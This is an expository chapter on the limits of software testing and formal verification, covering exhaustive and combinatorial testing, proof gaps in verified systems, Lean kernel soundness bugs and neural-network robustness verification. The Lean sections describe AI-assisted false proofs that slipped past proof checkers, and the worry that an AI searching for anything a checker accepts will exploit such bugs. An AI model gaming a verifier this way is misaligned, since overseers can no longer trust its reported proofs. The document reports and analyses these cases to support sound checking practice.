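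Testers can try every value of a setting that has only four. In *RLibm-MultiRound*, Park, Kim and Nagarakatte (2025) ran their new versions of 12 functions on all 4 billion inputs in each of the four rounding modes, and every result was correctly rounded. Their earlier library switched to rounding to nearest before each calculation. When they disabled that switch, the library gave wrong answers for about 100 inputs.

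Larger memories are much harder to test exhaustively. One kilobyte can be in 2^8192 different states, and although a program may never reach most of them, the tester has to show which ones it can reach. Ashmore notes that this is a particular problem with black-box software, because the tester doesn't know its internal state.

Timing multiplies the cases as well. A controller that reads an 8-bit sensor ten times a second receives 80 bits each second, so one second of input has 2^80 possible sequences. Testing them all at a billion tests a second would take 38 million years.

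With concurrent programs, the order of events matters too. If two threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) take 10 steps each, the steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a tool that controls the order can try them all. With 30 steps each, there are about 10^17 ways. Repeating a run samples only the orders the machine happens to produce. The work of Mikaitis and colleagues helped to expose a deadlock in Julia, in which threads wait for one another forever, that was related to using a large number of threads. A single-threaded run with the same inputs would probably have missed it.

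When errors come from hardware or another component, engineers can exhaustively test only the errors they assume are possible. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) presents a routine that corrects slightly inaccurate results. The routine returned the correctly rounded result in all of its roughly 67 million test cases, which combined every single-precision value between 1 and 2 with every error from −7 to 0 ulps, but the tests did not cover an error of −8 ulps. A tester can imitate radiation damage by flipping each bit of a small memory in turn, but cannot try every combination of flips or every way a chip might wear out. Gladman and colleagues also warn that the same program can give different results on working Intel and AMD processors, which implement some instructions differently.

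Testing every input does not help if the criterion for passing is wrong. According to Mikaitis and colleagues, the GNU C library's own tests for most formats flag an error only if it exceeds 9 units in the last place (ulps). Gladman and colleagues measured the worst errors of the library's four single-precision Bessel functions at between 8.98 and 9.00 ulps. The developers appear to have improved these functions only until they passed. The functions would still pass if every input were tested against the same limit.

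### Covering many cases with few runs

Testers often divide inputs into equivalence classes, sets that they expect the program to treat alike, and run one or two tests from each. For example, a program that returns the smallest of three 32-bit integers has 2^96 possible inputs, but three numbers can be ordered in only 13 ways, counting ties. If the program only compares the numbers and returns one of them, 13 tests cover every input. That assumption fails if the program compares two numbers by subtracting them, because the difference between a large positive number and a large negative one doesn't fit in 32 bits. The tester has to read the code to rule this out.

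In the programming forum thread *Printing floating points*, Carneal (2021) endorses a similar plan by Ola Fosheim Grøstad for testing a routine that writes whole numbers as text. Faults are most likely where the number of digits changes, so the numbers around 10 and 100 need tests. The numbers from 12 to 98 and from 102 to 998 can be skipped if a tester can prove that a routine that works up to 11 also works in the first range, and that one that works up to 101 also works in the second. Without that proof, choosing which numbers to test this way is an educated guess.

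When inputs such as lists have no maximum size, testers can run every case up to a small size and assume that any fault will appear in at least one of them. For a sorting program, lists of one to eight different items can be arranged in only 46,233 ways. The assumption is often reasonable, because a routine that puts two items in the wrong order will usually do so in a short list. But many sorting routines use one simple method for short lists and another method for longer ones. If the switch comes at 16 items, these tests never run the second method. A structural coverage report would show the omission, but not a fault that appears only when a list is too long to fit in memory.

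### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing assumes that a failure depends on only a few factors at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. Because the fault depends on two factors, a set of tests that includes every pair of values for any two factors will trigger it. A set that includes every combination of values for any three factors is a 3-way covering array, and 4-way and higher arrays are defined the same way.

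Testing every combination of a few settings, rather than every possible case, can greatly reduce the number of tests. *Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST tutorial by Kuhn, describes a system with 34 on-off switches, which can be set in 2^34 (about 17 billion) ways. Trying them all at one test a second would take 544 years. Yet 33 tests are enough to include every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 are enough for any four. Each test sets all 34 switches at once, so it covers 5,984 of the 47,872 three-switch combinations. At a million tests a second, though, trying all 17 billion settings would take less than five hours, and a team would have little reason to run only 33 tests.

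The method can find omissions that code coverage misses. The faulty press program described earlier ignores the emergency stop, so it wrongly starts the motor when the guard is closed, the button is down and the stop is engaged. Any 3-way covering array over the four inputs includes that combination, and such an array can be built with eight tests. The tester still has to list the emergency stop as a factor and take the expected result from the requirement.

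Whether testing combinations of three or four factors is enough depends on how many factors it takes to trigger real faults, which NIST researchers began studying in 1999. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) reports that a single factor caused 65% of the faults in data on recalled medical devices, and one or two factors caused 96%. Other software needs more factors tested together. For a web server, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* attributes about 40% of failures to a single value, 70% to one or two, and almost 90% to three or fewer. None of the ten data sets in Kuhn's slides includes a failure that required more than six factors.

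Based on such data, Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) say in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* that testers can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing would, with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. NIST calls tests of all 4-way to 6-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

### Faults that need more factors

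Testing every 4-way combination of factors cannot rule out a fault that needs five. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing*, suggest looking at similar systems. If failures in one type of application have never involved more than four factors over a long history, testing all combinations of up to five might be an appropriate goal.

This is sensible advice, but failure records overrepresent simple faults. With on-off switches and random inputs, a fault that needs two particular settings appears once in every four inputs, while one that needs ten appears once in 1,024. People therefore tend to find and repair the simple fault first. In Kuhn's slides, software with more testing or more users has a smaller share of single-factor failures, which fits this pattern. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*,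 closely reproduce the observed distribution from two assumptions, one about the conditions in a program's branches and the other about the share of combinations that testing has covered. If they are right, the faults left in a mature program may involve more factors than the faults already repaired.

The evidence for an upper limit of six is also thinner than it looks. An earlier summary by Kuhn found a maximum of four to six factors across six studies, but called the data "certainly not conclusive". In one of those studies, researchers had planted the faults. A limited number of observed failures also cannot rule out rare exceptions. Even if 300 independent failures all involved six factors or fewer, as many as 1% of all failures could involve more, at 95% confidence.

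Covering arrays catch some larger interactions by chance, because every test combines values of all the factors. In *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report a 5-way set that could detect every planted fault in a test program, including faults that needed up to nine factors. The chance of catching a fault this way falls quickly as the number of factors it needs grows. If the 85 tests for the 34 switches behaved like random settings, they would have a 74% chance of triggering a fault that needs six particular settings, but only an 8% chance of triggering one that needs ten.

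A team that wants a guarantee has to analyze the program itself. If the analysis proves that each output depends on at most three of the 34 switches, and on nothing else, then the 33 tests cover every case for every output. Kuhn and colleagues make their claim of equivalence with exhaustive testing conditional in the same way, and limit it to variables with a small set of discrete values. For a variable with many values, the tester must first choose a few, which again relies on the assumption behind equivalence classes. One of the web server's single-factor failures occurred when a file name exceeded a certain length, and a tester who tried only short names would have missed it in every combination. In another version of *Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn and Kacker add that timing can also undermine the method.

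Nor do 33 clean tests support a failure rate, because the tester chose them to cover combinations, not to match the operational profile.

### Choosing between enumeration, reasoning and statistics

For each claim, a team can work through the following steps:

1. List everything the result depends on, including stored state, order and timing, and count the combinations.
2. Divide the count by the number of tests the team can run and judge per second. If the answer fits the time available, the oracle is sound and the testers can put the system into every state on the list, test every case. The press has four on-off inputs and no stored state, so this takes 16 tests.
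3. If there are too many cases, but the property is precise and the team can inspect the program or its design, reason about all the cases at once, for example with a proof or a model checker (a tool that explores every reachable state of a model). Sometimes the reasoning only has to reduce the cases to a number the team can test.
4. If that isn't possible either, settle for a statistical claim, provided that the team knows the operational profile and can run enough tests for the failure rate it needs.
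5. If none of these works, change the system or narrow the claim.

A small change to the system can greatly reduce the number of cases to test. Suppose a safety check compares two 16-bit sensor readings, which gives it 4.3 billion possible inputs. If a designer rounds both readings to 8 bits first, the check has only 65,536. The team still has to test the rounding and show that the coarser readings are accurate enough to keep people safe.

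Ashmore gives an example of narrowing the claim. A monitoring program should put a system into a safe state under certain conditions, and perhaps only a few million inputs meet them. Testers can run all of those inputs and establish that, for the requirements and hardware tested, the program always acts when it should. That it never acts when nothing is wrong is a separate claim, for which a measured failure rate may be enough if false alarms do little harm.

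## Proving a property of a program, and finding what the proof leaves out

To prove something about a loop by induction, as Dijkstra did, a programmer needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass keeps true. This program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results:

```
total = 0
for each x in items:
    total = total + 2 * x
return total
```

Release notes from Lean (2026), a programming language that can also check proofs, use almost the same loop as an example. The claim is that the result is always even if the items are whole numbers, and the invariant is "total is even". Before the first pass, total is 0, which is even. Each pass adds 2x, which is also even, so total stays even. The invariant therefore still holds after the last pass, when the program returns total. This argument doesn't depend on the number of items, so it covers lists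 of any length.

This shows only that if the loop finishes, the result is even. A loop over a finite list finishes because each pass uses up one item. For a loop that repeats until some condition holds, the programmer must also prove that it finishes, usually by finding a whole number that shrinks on every pass and can't go below zero.

Finding the right invariant is often harder than checking it. Suppose the programmer wants to prove that total is never 7. This is true, but it fails as an invariant because it allows total to be 5, and 5 plus 2 × 1 is 7. The programmer has to prove the stronger statement that total is even, which rules out both 5 and 7. In Lean, the programmer writes the invariant next to the loop. A tool turns it into a few small logical statements, proves those it can, and leaves the rest to the programmer.

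A program that always returned 0 would also return an even number. Proving that the loop computes the right answer requires the invariant "total is twice the sum of the items so far". This stronger proof also assumes that the total never overflows. Lean's whole numbers have no upper limit, but an unsigned 32-bit number wraps round to 0 after 4,294,967,295. With one item of 2^31, a 32-bit version of the loop would return 0, which is even but not twice the sum.

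### Model checking

A model checker can check a property without an invariant. Its user describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them, and the tool follows every step from the starting state until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it prints the steps that led there.

Suppose two threads each need locks A and B to do their work, then release both and start again. Thread 1 takes A first and thread 2 takes B first. Each thread can hold no lock, one or both, which gives nine combinations, and the system can reach six of them. In one of the six, thread 1 holds A and waits for B while thread 2 holds B and waits for A, so both are stuck. If the designer makes both threads take A first, the system can reach only five states, and in none of them are both threads stuck. Those five states cover every possible run, even if the threads run forever.

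Checking each state of a program once can take far less work than trying every order of events. Two threads of 30 steps each can interleave in about 10^17 ways, but they have only 31 × 31 = 961 combinations of positions. If nothing else affects what happens next, a verification tool has to visit each combination only once.

The number of states still grows very quickly, a problem known as state explosion. Ten such threads have 31^10 combinations of positions, about 820 trillion, and a single 32-bit variable can multiply that by 4.3 billion. Some tools use one formula to represent a huge set of states, or skip thread orderings that don't affect the outcome. Others check only a limited number of steps, such as the first 50, which can find a fault in those steps but can't rule one out later.

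Users can also simplify the model, for example by replacing a temperature with "above the limit" or "below the limit". The tool's conclusion then applies to the real program only if the simplification left out nothing that affects the property being proved. The five-state model above assumes that the locks work and that neither thread crashes while holding one.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

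In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that people sometimes cite as a reason software can't be proved correct. It concerns properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No tool can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints 7. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when P finishes, so such a tool could be used to decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

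The theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but not a proof about a particular program, such as the loop above. It also doesn't rule out a tool that sometimes returns "don't know", or one that handles only finite-state systems, where exploring every state is possible in principle even if it would take too long.

Formal proof also allows a useful division of labour. A person or an AI system looks for a proof by any means, including guesswork, and a fairly small program checks each step. The search may fail, but if it produces a proof that passes the check, nobody has to trust the person or system that found it.

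### Testing a compiler with a proof

Researchers have tested formally verified software with the same tools they use on other software, and the failures help show what the proofs don't cover. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should output, so the researchers compiled each one with several compilers and treated the majority result as correct. Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, since correct compilers may produce different results for those.

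Over three years, researchers testing compilers with randomly generated programs reported more than 325 bugs to the teams behind 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Adding the random programs to the existing test suites for GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers, did not significantly raise code coverage, but the programs exposed bugs that those suites had missed.

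Majority voting would miss an error that most compilers share, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, found that separately written programs often failed together.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs in which CompCert produced wrong code, all in the unproved front end that prepares the source for those steps. Two more bugs occurred because the specification of the PowerPC processor did not limit a number to the 16 bits available for it. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the oversized numbers.

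Csmith's tests found bugs in the middle of every other compiler tested, where optimisation happens, but none in that part of CompCert. After the developers extended the proof to cover some of the front end, about six years of processor time revealed no case where the development version generated wrong code. This evidence is impressive, but it covers only the parts of C that Csmith generated, which did not include floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory.

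### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code and tested it with lost packets, duplicated packets and failing disks. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The layer connecting proved code to the network and disk | 11 |
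| The tools that run the proof | 3 |
| The specification | 2 |
| The protocols that keep the servers consistent | 0 |

The study took more than eight months and included a specific search for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature systems without proofs. The components where bugs did turn up typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of what the proofs assumed to be correct.

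Many of the 11 bugs came from wrong assumptions about the operating system. Verdi, one of the three systems, relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

Another Verdi bug shows that proved code can itself crash. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, a function generated from proved code called itself so many times that the program ran out of stack memory. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it used.

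The specification bugs are harder to find by running the system, because nothing goes wrong. IronFleet, another of the systems, recognised duplicate requests and carried out each one only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification did not cover the feature and did not regard it as part of the property they had proved. Both sides have a point, but without the feature, a customer's bank transfer could happen twice.

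In Chapar, the third system, a check was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. It tested the wrong variable, so it always passed. The proof tools also had bugs, two of which could make them accept incorrect programs.

### What seL4's proofs assume

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, publish a list of what their proofs take for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes:

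- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others;
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel;
- the hardware, including the management of its caches;
- devices that write directly to memory, which could overwrite the kernel if they misbehaved.

The kernel uses virtual memory to keep programs apart. People had to work out the conditions for virtual memory that the kernel must satisfy while it runs. The proof shows that the kernel satisfies those conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the list of conditions is complete.

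Only the proof that secrets do not leak relies on the assumption that timing reveals nothing about them. The hardware model leaves out timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

The list of assumptions can also get shorter. The original proof (Klein 2009) assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors, another tool now checks the compiled program against the proved source, so with the right settings users no longer have to trust the compiler. Writing assumptions down is useful in practice because each one can become a separate task for testing, inspection or another proof. But the list covers only what must be true for the proofs to hold. As the seL4 project acknowledges elsewhere, users may also expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture.

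### Lean-zip

A case from April 2026 shows several of these gaps in one small program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, one of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original.

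The theorem is strong and covers an enormous number of inputs, but on its own it would allow some useless programs. If "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged, the theorem would still hold. It also doesn't cover how decompression handles a file that lean-zip's compressor did not produce, which is the kind of file an attacker would send. The project has other proofs about the compression format and its checksums, so a reader would need to examine them all to know what they cover together.

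The program's examiner gave the code to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to test. The examiner first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not assume the code had no bugs and give up. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that bombard software with generated inputs, and ran them for about 19 hours alongside tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib.

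After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the Lean code of the application, but four inputs caused crashes. They led to two bugs:

- **A crash in the archive parser.** A ZIP file's header gives the size of the data inside. Lean-zip believed this number without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request more memory than the machine had, and it crashed. The parser had no theorems at all.
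- **A buffer overflow in Lean's runtime**, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but allowed the program to read far more into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a proposed fix was awaiting approval when the article appeared.

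A header with the largest possible size was also enough to trigger the second bug. If the parser had checked the size first, neither bug would have been reachable this way, although the runtime bug could still have affected other Lean programs.

The clean result for the application code is good evidence for writing such a program in Lean, but weaker evidence for what the proofs added. The tools mostly looked for crashes and memory errors, not for wrongly decompressed data, so the runs did little to test the theorem itself. Lean also prevents most memory errors by design, with or without proofs. In its own assessment, made without knowing about the proofs, Claude credited Lean's type system.

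Lean's slides from June 2026 show a revised theorem in which the caller sets a maximum output size, replacing the fixed limit of 1 gigabyte. The theorem holds if the original data fits within that maximum. Even a finished proof may therefore change as people learn what the program needs.

### When the proof checker is wrong

Lean programs rely on the runtime, and Lean proofs also rely on the kernel, the part of Lean that checks them. (It is unrelated to operating-system kernels such as seL4.) A soundness bug in the kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement. A single such bug can be used to "prove" anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

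On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language.

skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from the maintainers' postmortem, which explains how the disproof got past the kernel. Lean's types can have parameters, as in "list of numbers". When the kernel processed certain nested types, it first built a simplified helper type. This step dropped any parameter that the type's contents never mentioned, so the kernel never checked it. The disproof contained a meaningless expression in such a parameter.

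Nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated bug that made it accept this kind of meaningless expression. Its developer had fixed that bug about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so a current copy should have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's maintainers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

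It was one of several soundness bugs that people found with AI that summer. Lean's notes for 22 July describe an earlier one, and the September notes describe three more:

| Fixed | Found by | What went wrong | Repair | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel accepted a definition containing a variable that nothing defined | Reject such definitions | Comparator was unaffected |
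| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel skipped some type parameters | Check them | Comparator was fooled, as was an old nanoda |
| 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Earlier comparisons could change the result of later ones | Store each comparison separately | Nanoda catches both known exploits |
| 14 September | Selsam, with the same models | If the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it treated it as not being one | Reject the expression | Nanoda was fooled too |
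| 14 September | Selsam, with the same models | A 32-bit counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Freeze the counter before it wraps | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

Lean's developers recommend the comparator tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest. It protects against proofs that interfere with the running Lean program, but it can still share a fault with the official kernel. In August, Lean fixed three further soundness bugs, one of which could also make comparator accept an invalid proof.

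Other proof assistants have had such bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions Isabelle as an example, which seL4's developers use. The developers consider an error in the prover much less likely to cause trouble than a wrong assumption about the hardware or about the code the proof leaves out.

That still seems right for proofs by honest developers, because the September bugs required deliberately constructed inputs, not ordinary source code. But a developer who accepts proofs from strangers, or from an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept, has more reason to worry. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying of the July bug that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

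### What a second checker adds

Brossard concluded from the Collatz case that independent rechecking had not been enough, but Lean's maintainers concluded that it still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. They disagree partly about who might produce a false proof.

A false proof that gets past one checker by accident is unlikely to get past another whose bugs are unrelated. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes this argument about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, whose 17 million lines of Lean are too many for anyone to read. But an attacker can look for a bug in each checker and build one proof that exploits both. Each added checker makes such an attack harder, provided that users keep all of them up to date.

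The checkers also have to differ from one another. Brossard's version of the July exploit passed leanchecker, which replays a proof through Lean's own kernel. The checker Lean4lean had the same bug because its developers had based it on the official kernel. Even checkers with separate code can contain the same mistake, and nanoda also had the second September bug.

Lean's developers now run a public collection of checkers and test them on known bad proofs. They built one test, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, from the July exploit. Of the 19 entries, 15 reject the proof, an old version of the official kernel and an entry called "parse-only" accept it, and the other two neither accept nor reject it. This is regression testing, so it only covers tricks that somebody has already discovered.

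Some proofs also rely on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch between two versions of one Lean function, found while using GPT-5.6. When called to extract one byte of text at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used the two results to derive a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

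The proof used an option called native_decide, which accepts results from compiled code. The kernel was not at fault, but the option adds the compiler to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to mean anything. Lean can list the axioms (unproved starting points) behind a theorem, and here the list included an extra one from this option. Lean's contributors fixed a related memory fault within about three hours and the disagreement itself within five days. In the July case, listing the axioms gave no warning because the false proof used no suspicious ones.

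### Reading a proof claim

Suppose a supplier offers a sorting library that is "formally verified". A buyer can examine the claim in four steps.

1. **Read the exact theorem.** Find the statement that the checker accepted, including every condition attached to it. If it covers lists of fewer than a million items, the buyer has no guarantee about longer ones. Check that it refers to the version of the code on sale, because even a small change requires a new check.

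2. **Look for a bad program that would satisfy it.** If the theorem says only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. If it adds that the output is as long as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. The theorem needs to say that every item appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. A buyer with the source code can also break a feature on purpose and run the proof again, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. This is mutation testing with the proof in place of the tests: if the broken version still passes, the specification does not cover that feature.

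3. **List the code the theorem leaves out.** The library may read its items from a file, convert them from text and send the result over a network. Each of these parts needs tests of its own, especially where it passes data to the proved code. The tests should include damaged files, false sizes, full disks and lists long enough to exhaust the memory, since the sorting function may be correct in principle and still crash.

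4. **Identify the trusted base.** Ask which compiler, runtime, hardware and proof checker the supplier relied on, and which axioms the proof uses. Then run the proof through current versions of at least two checkers with separate code. If the supplier will not release the proof, the buyer can't do this and has only the supplier's word that a checker accepted it.

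## Testing and verifying neural networks

A sorting library can be proved correct against an exact definition of sorting, but nobody can write such a definition for "recognise pedestrians". A camera image is a grid of brightness values, and no known formula over those values is true exactly when the image shows a person. If engineers had such a formula, they could program it instead of using a neural network. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that safety requirements concern objects and how they move, not pixels. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, states that formal verification often cannot deal with properties of this kind. Developers therefore use human labels as the test oracle, which covers only the images that somebody has labelled.

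Structural coverage doesn't help either. A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through simple functions and repeats this layer by layer. The same few lines of code run for every image, so one photograph of an empty road can bring statement coverage close to 100%, even if the weights are random.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Each neuron is a unit in a layer of the network, and the number it outputs is its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t in at least one test. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67% when t is 0 and 17% when t is 0.75.

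In DeepXplore's experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits reached 57.7% to 83.6% neuron coverage on three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage. Different networks and activation thresholds could explain the gap, so a coverage figure means little unless the tester also states the threshold.

Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They started from two standard attack algorithms, which make small changes to an image in order to fool a network, and modified them so that the changes also activated more neurons. Using eight networks that read digits, classified photographs or steered a car, they generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. For each of three qualities, they obtained 64 correlations with neuron coverage:

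| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| How often the images fooled the network | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images looked | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the predictions were spread | 3 | 21 |

Higher neuron coverage usually brought no benefit and often came with worse tests. This may be partly due to the method, because an attack that must also activate more neurons has less freedom to fool the network. All the failures were artificial, so the study doesn't show how neuron coverage relates to ordinary mistakes such as missing a pedestrian at dusk. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

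Some earlier studies found that tests with high coverage revealed more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that these faults probably came from the deliberate search for inputs that fool the network, not from the coverage. Such inputs are spread throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up, while natural images are very sparse in it.

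Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer criterion published in 2023, measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. One flaw is that its score can fall when a tester adds tests, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. For a single neuron, the score is the variance of its activations. Two tests with activations of 10 and −10 score 100, but adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5.

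NLC handles this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the small activations come first and 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues concluded that neural coverage provides limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. Testers might still get an idea for a new test from a neuron that no existing test activates, but a high coverage score is not a good reason to accept a network.

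### Local robustness

Without a full specification, engineers can still check a partial one. Most people would agree that a change too small to see should not make a network mistake a pedestrian for empty road. A network is locally robust at an input x if it predicts the same class for every input within distance e of x. For images, distance usually means the largest change to any one brightness value. If e is 2/255, all the values may change at once, each by up to two of its 255 steps in either direction.

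Testing every such change is infeasible, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can take five settings, there are about 10^2147 possible images. A verifier has to analyse all of them at once.

### Certifying robustness with interval bounds

The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. Consider a network with one input, two neurons and one output:

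```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, x - 1)
score = h1 - h2 - 0.5
```

A positive score means "pedestrian". When x is 3, h1 is 3, h2 is 2 and the score is 0.5.

To check robustness for e = 0.2, the verifier considers every x from 2.8 to 3.2. Then h1 lies between 2.8 and 3.2, and h2 between 1.8 and 2.2. The lowest score these ranges allow is 2.8 − 2.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is still positive, so the verifier has proved that the network answers "pedestrian" for every x in the range.

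The method is less successful with larger distances:

| e | Score according to interval bounds | Verdict | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Robust | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Unknown | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | −3.9 to 4.7 | Unknown | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 2.6 | −4.7 to 5.1 | Unknown | −0.1 to 0.5 |

When e is 0.5, the lower bound of −0.5 combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2. No input produces both, because h1 and h2 rise and fall together, but the intervals don't capture that. The network is robust in the second and third rows but not the fourth, and the verdict is "unknown" in all three. In a deep network, each layer can widen the intervals further.

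### Complete verifiers

A verifier can settle the unknown cases by splitting the range of x. When e is 2.2, x runs from 0.8 to 5.2. If x is below 1, h2 is 0 and the score is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. If x is 1 or more, the score is x − (x − 1) − 0.5, which is always 0.5. The score is positive in both parts, so the network is robust. When e is 2.6, the part below 1 includes x = 0.4, a counterexample with a score of −0.1.

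Given enough time, a complete verifier can settle any query in its class this way. Each neuron of this kind is either off (outputs 0) or on, so 300 neurons have 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. To avoid listing them all, the verifier first computes bounds for a whole region and splits the region only if the bounds are inconclusive. The leading tools also replace plain intervals with straight-line bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the input. In the example, such bounds would certify e = 0.5 without splitting.

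Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how these tools performed on the main track's 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

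The winner's results on six of the 24 sets of queries show how little the size of a network says about the difficulty of verifying it:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
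| Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Classifying images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Classifying images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Even the largest of these networks is far smaller than a frontier AI model. It did well partly because some of its queries changed only one pixel. The organisers of the transformer set had removed the queries that a simple method could settle. The overall figure of 94% therefore depends heavily on which queries people submitted, and almost a third of the queries came from the sentence task.

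A verifier can settle a property by refuting it, so a settled property doesn't necessarily show that the network is robust. In the sentence task, α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties. Some of these refutations may matter little in practice, because each input is a list of 30 numbers that represents a sentence, and a counterexample might not correspond to a sentence anyone could write.

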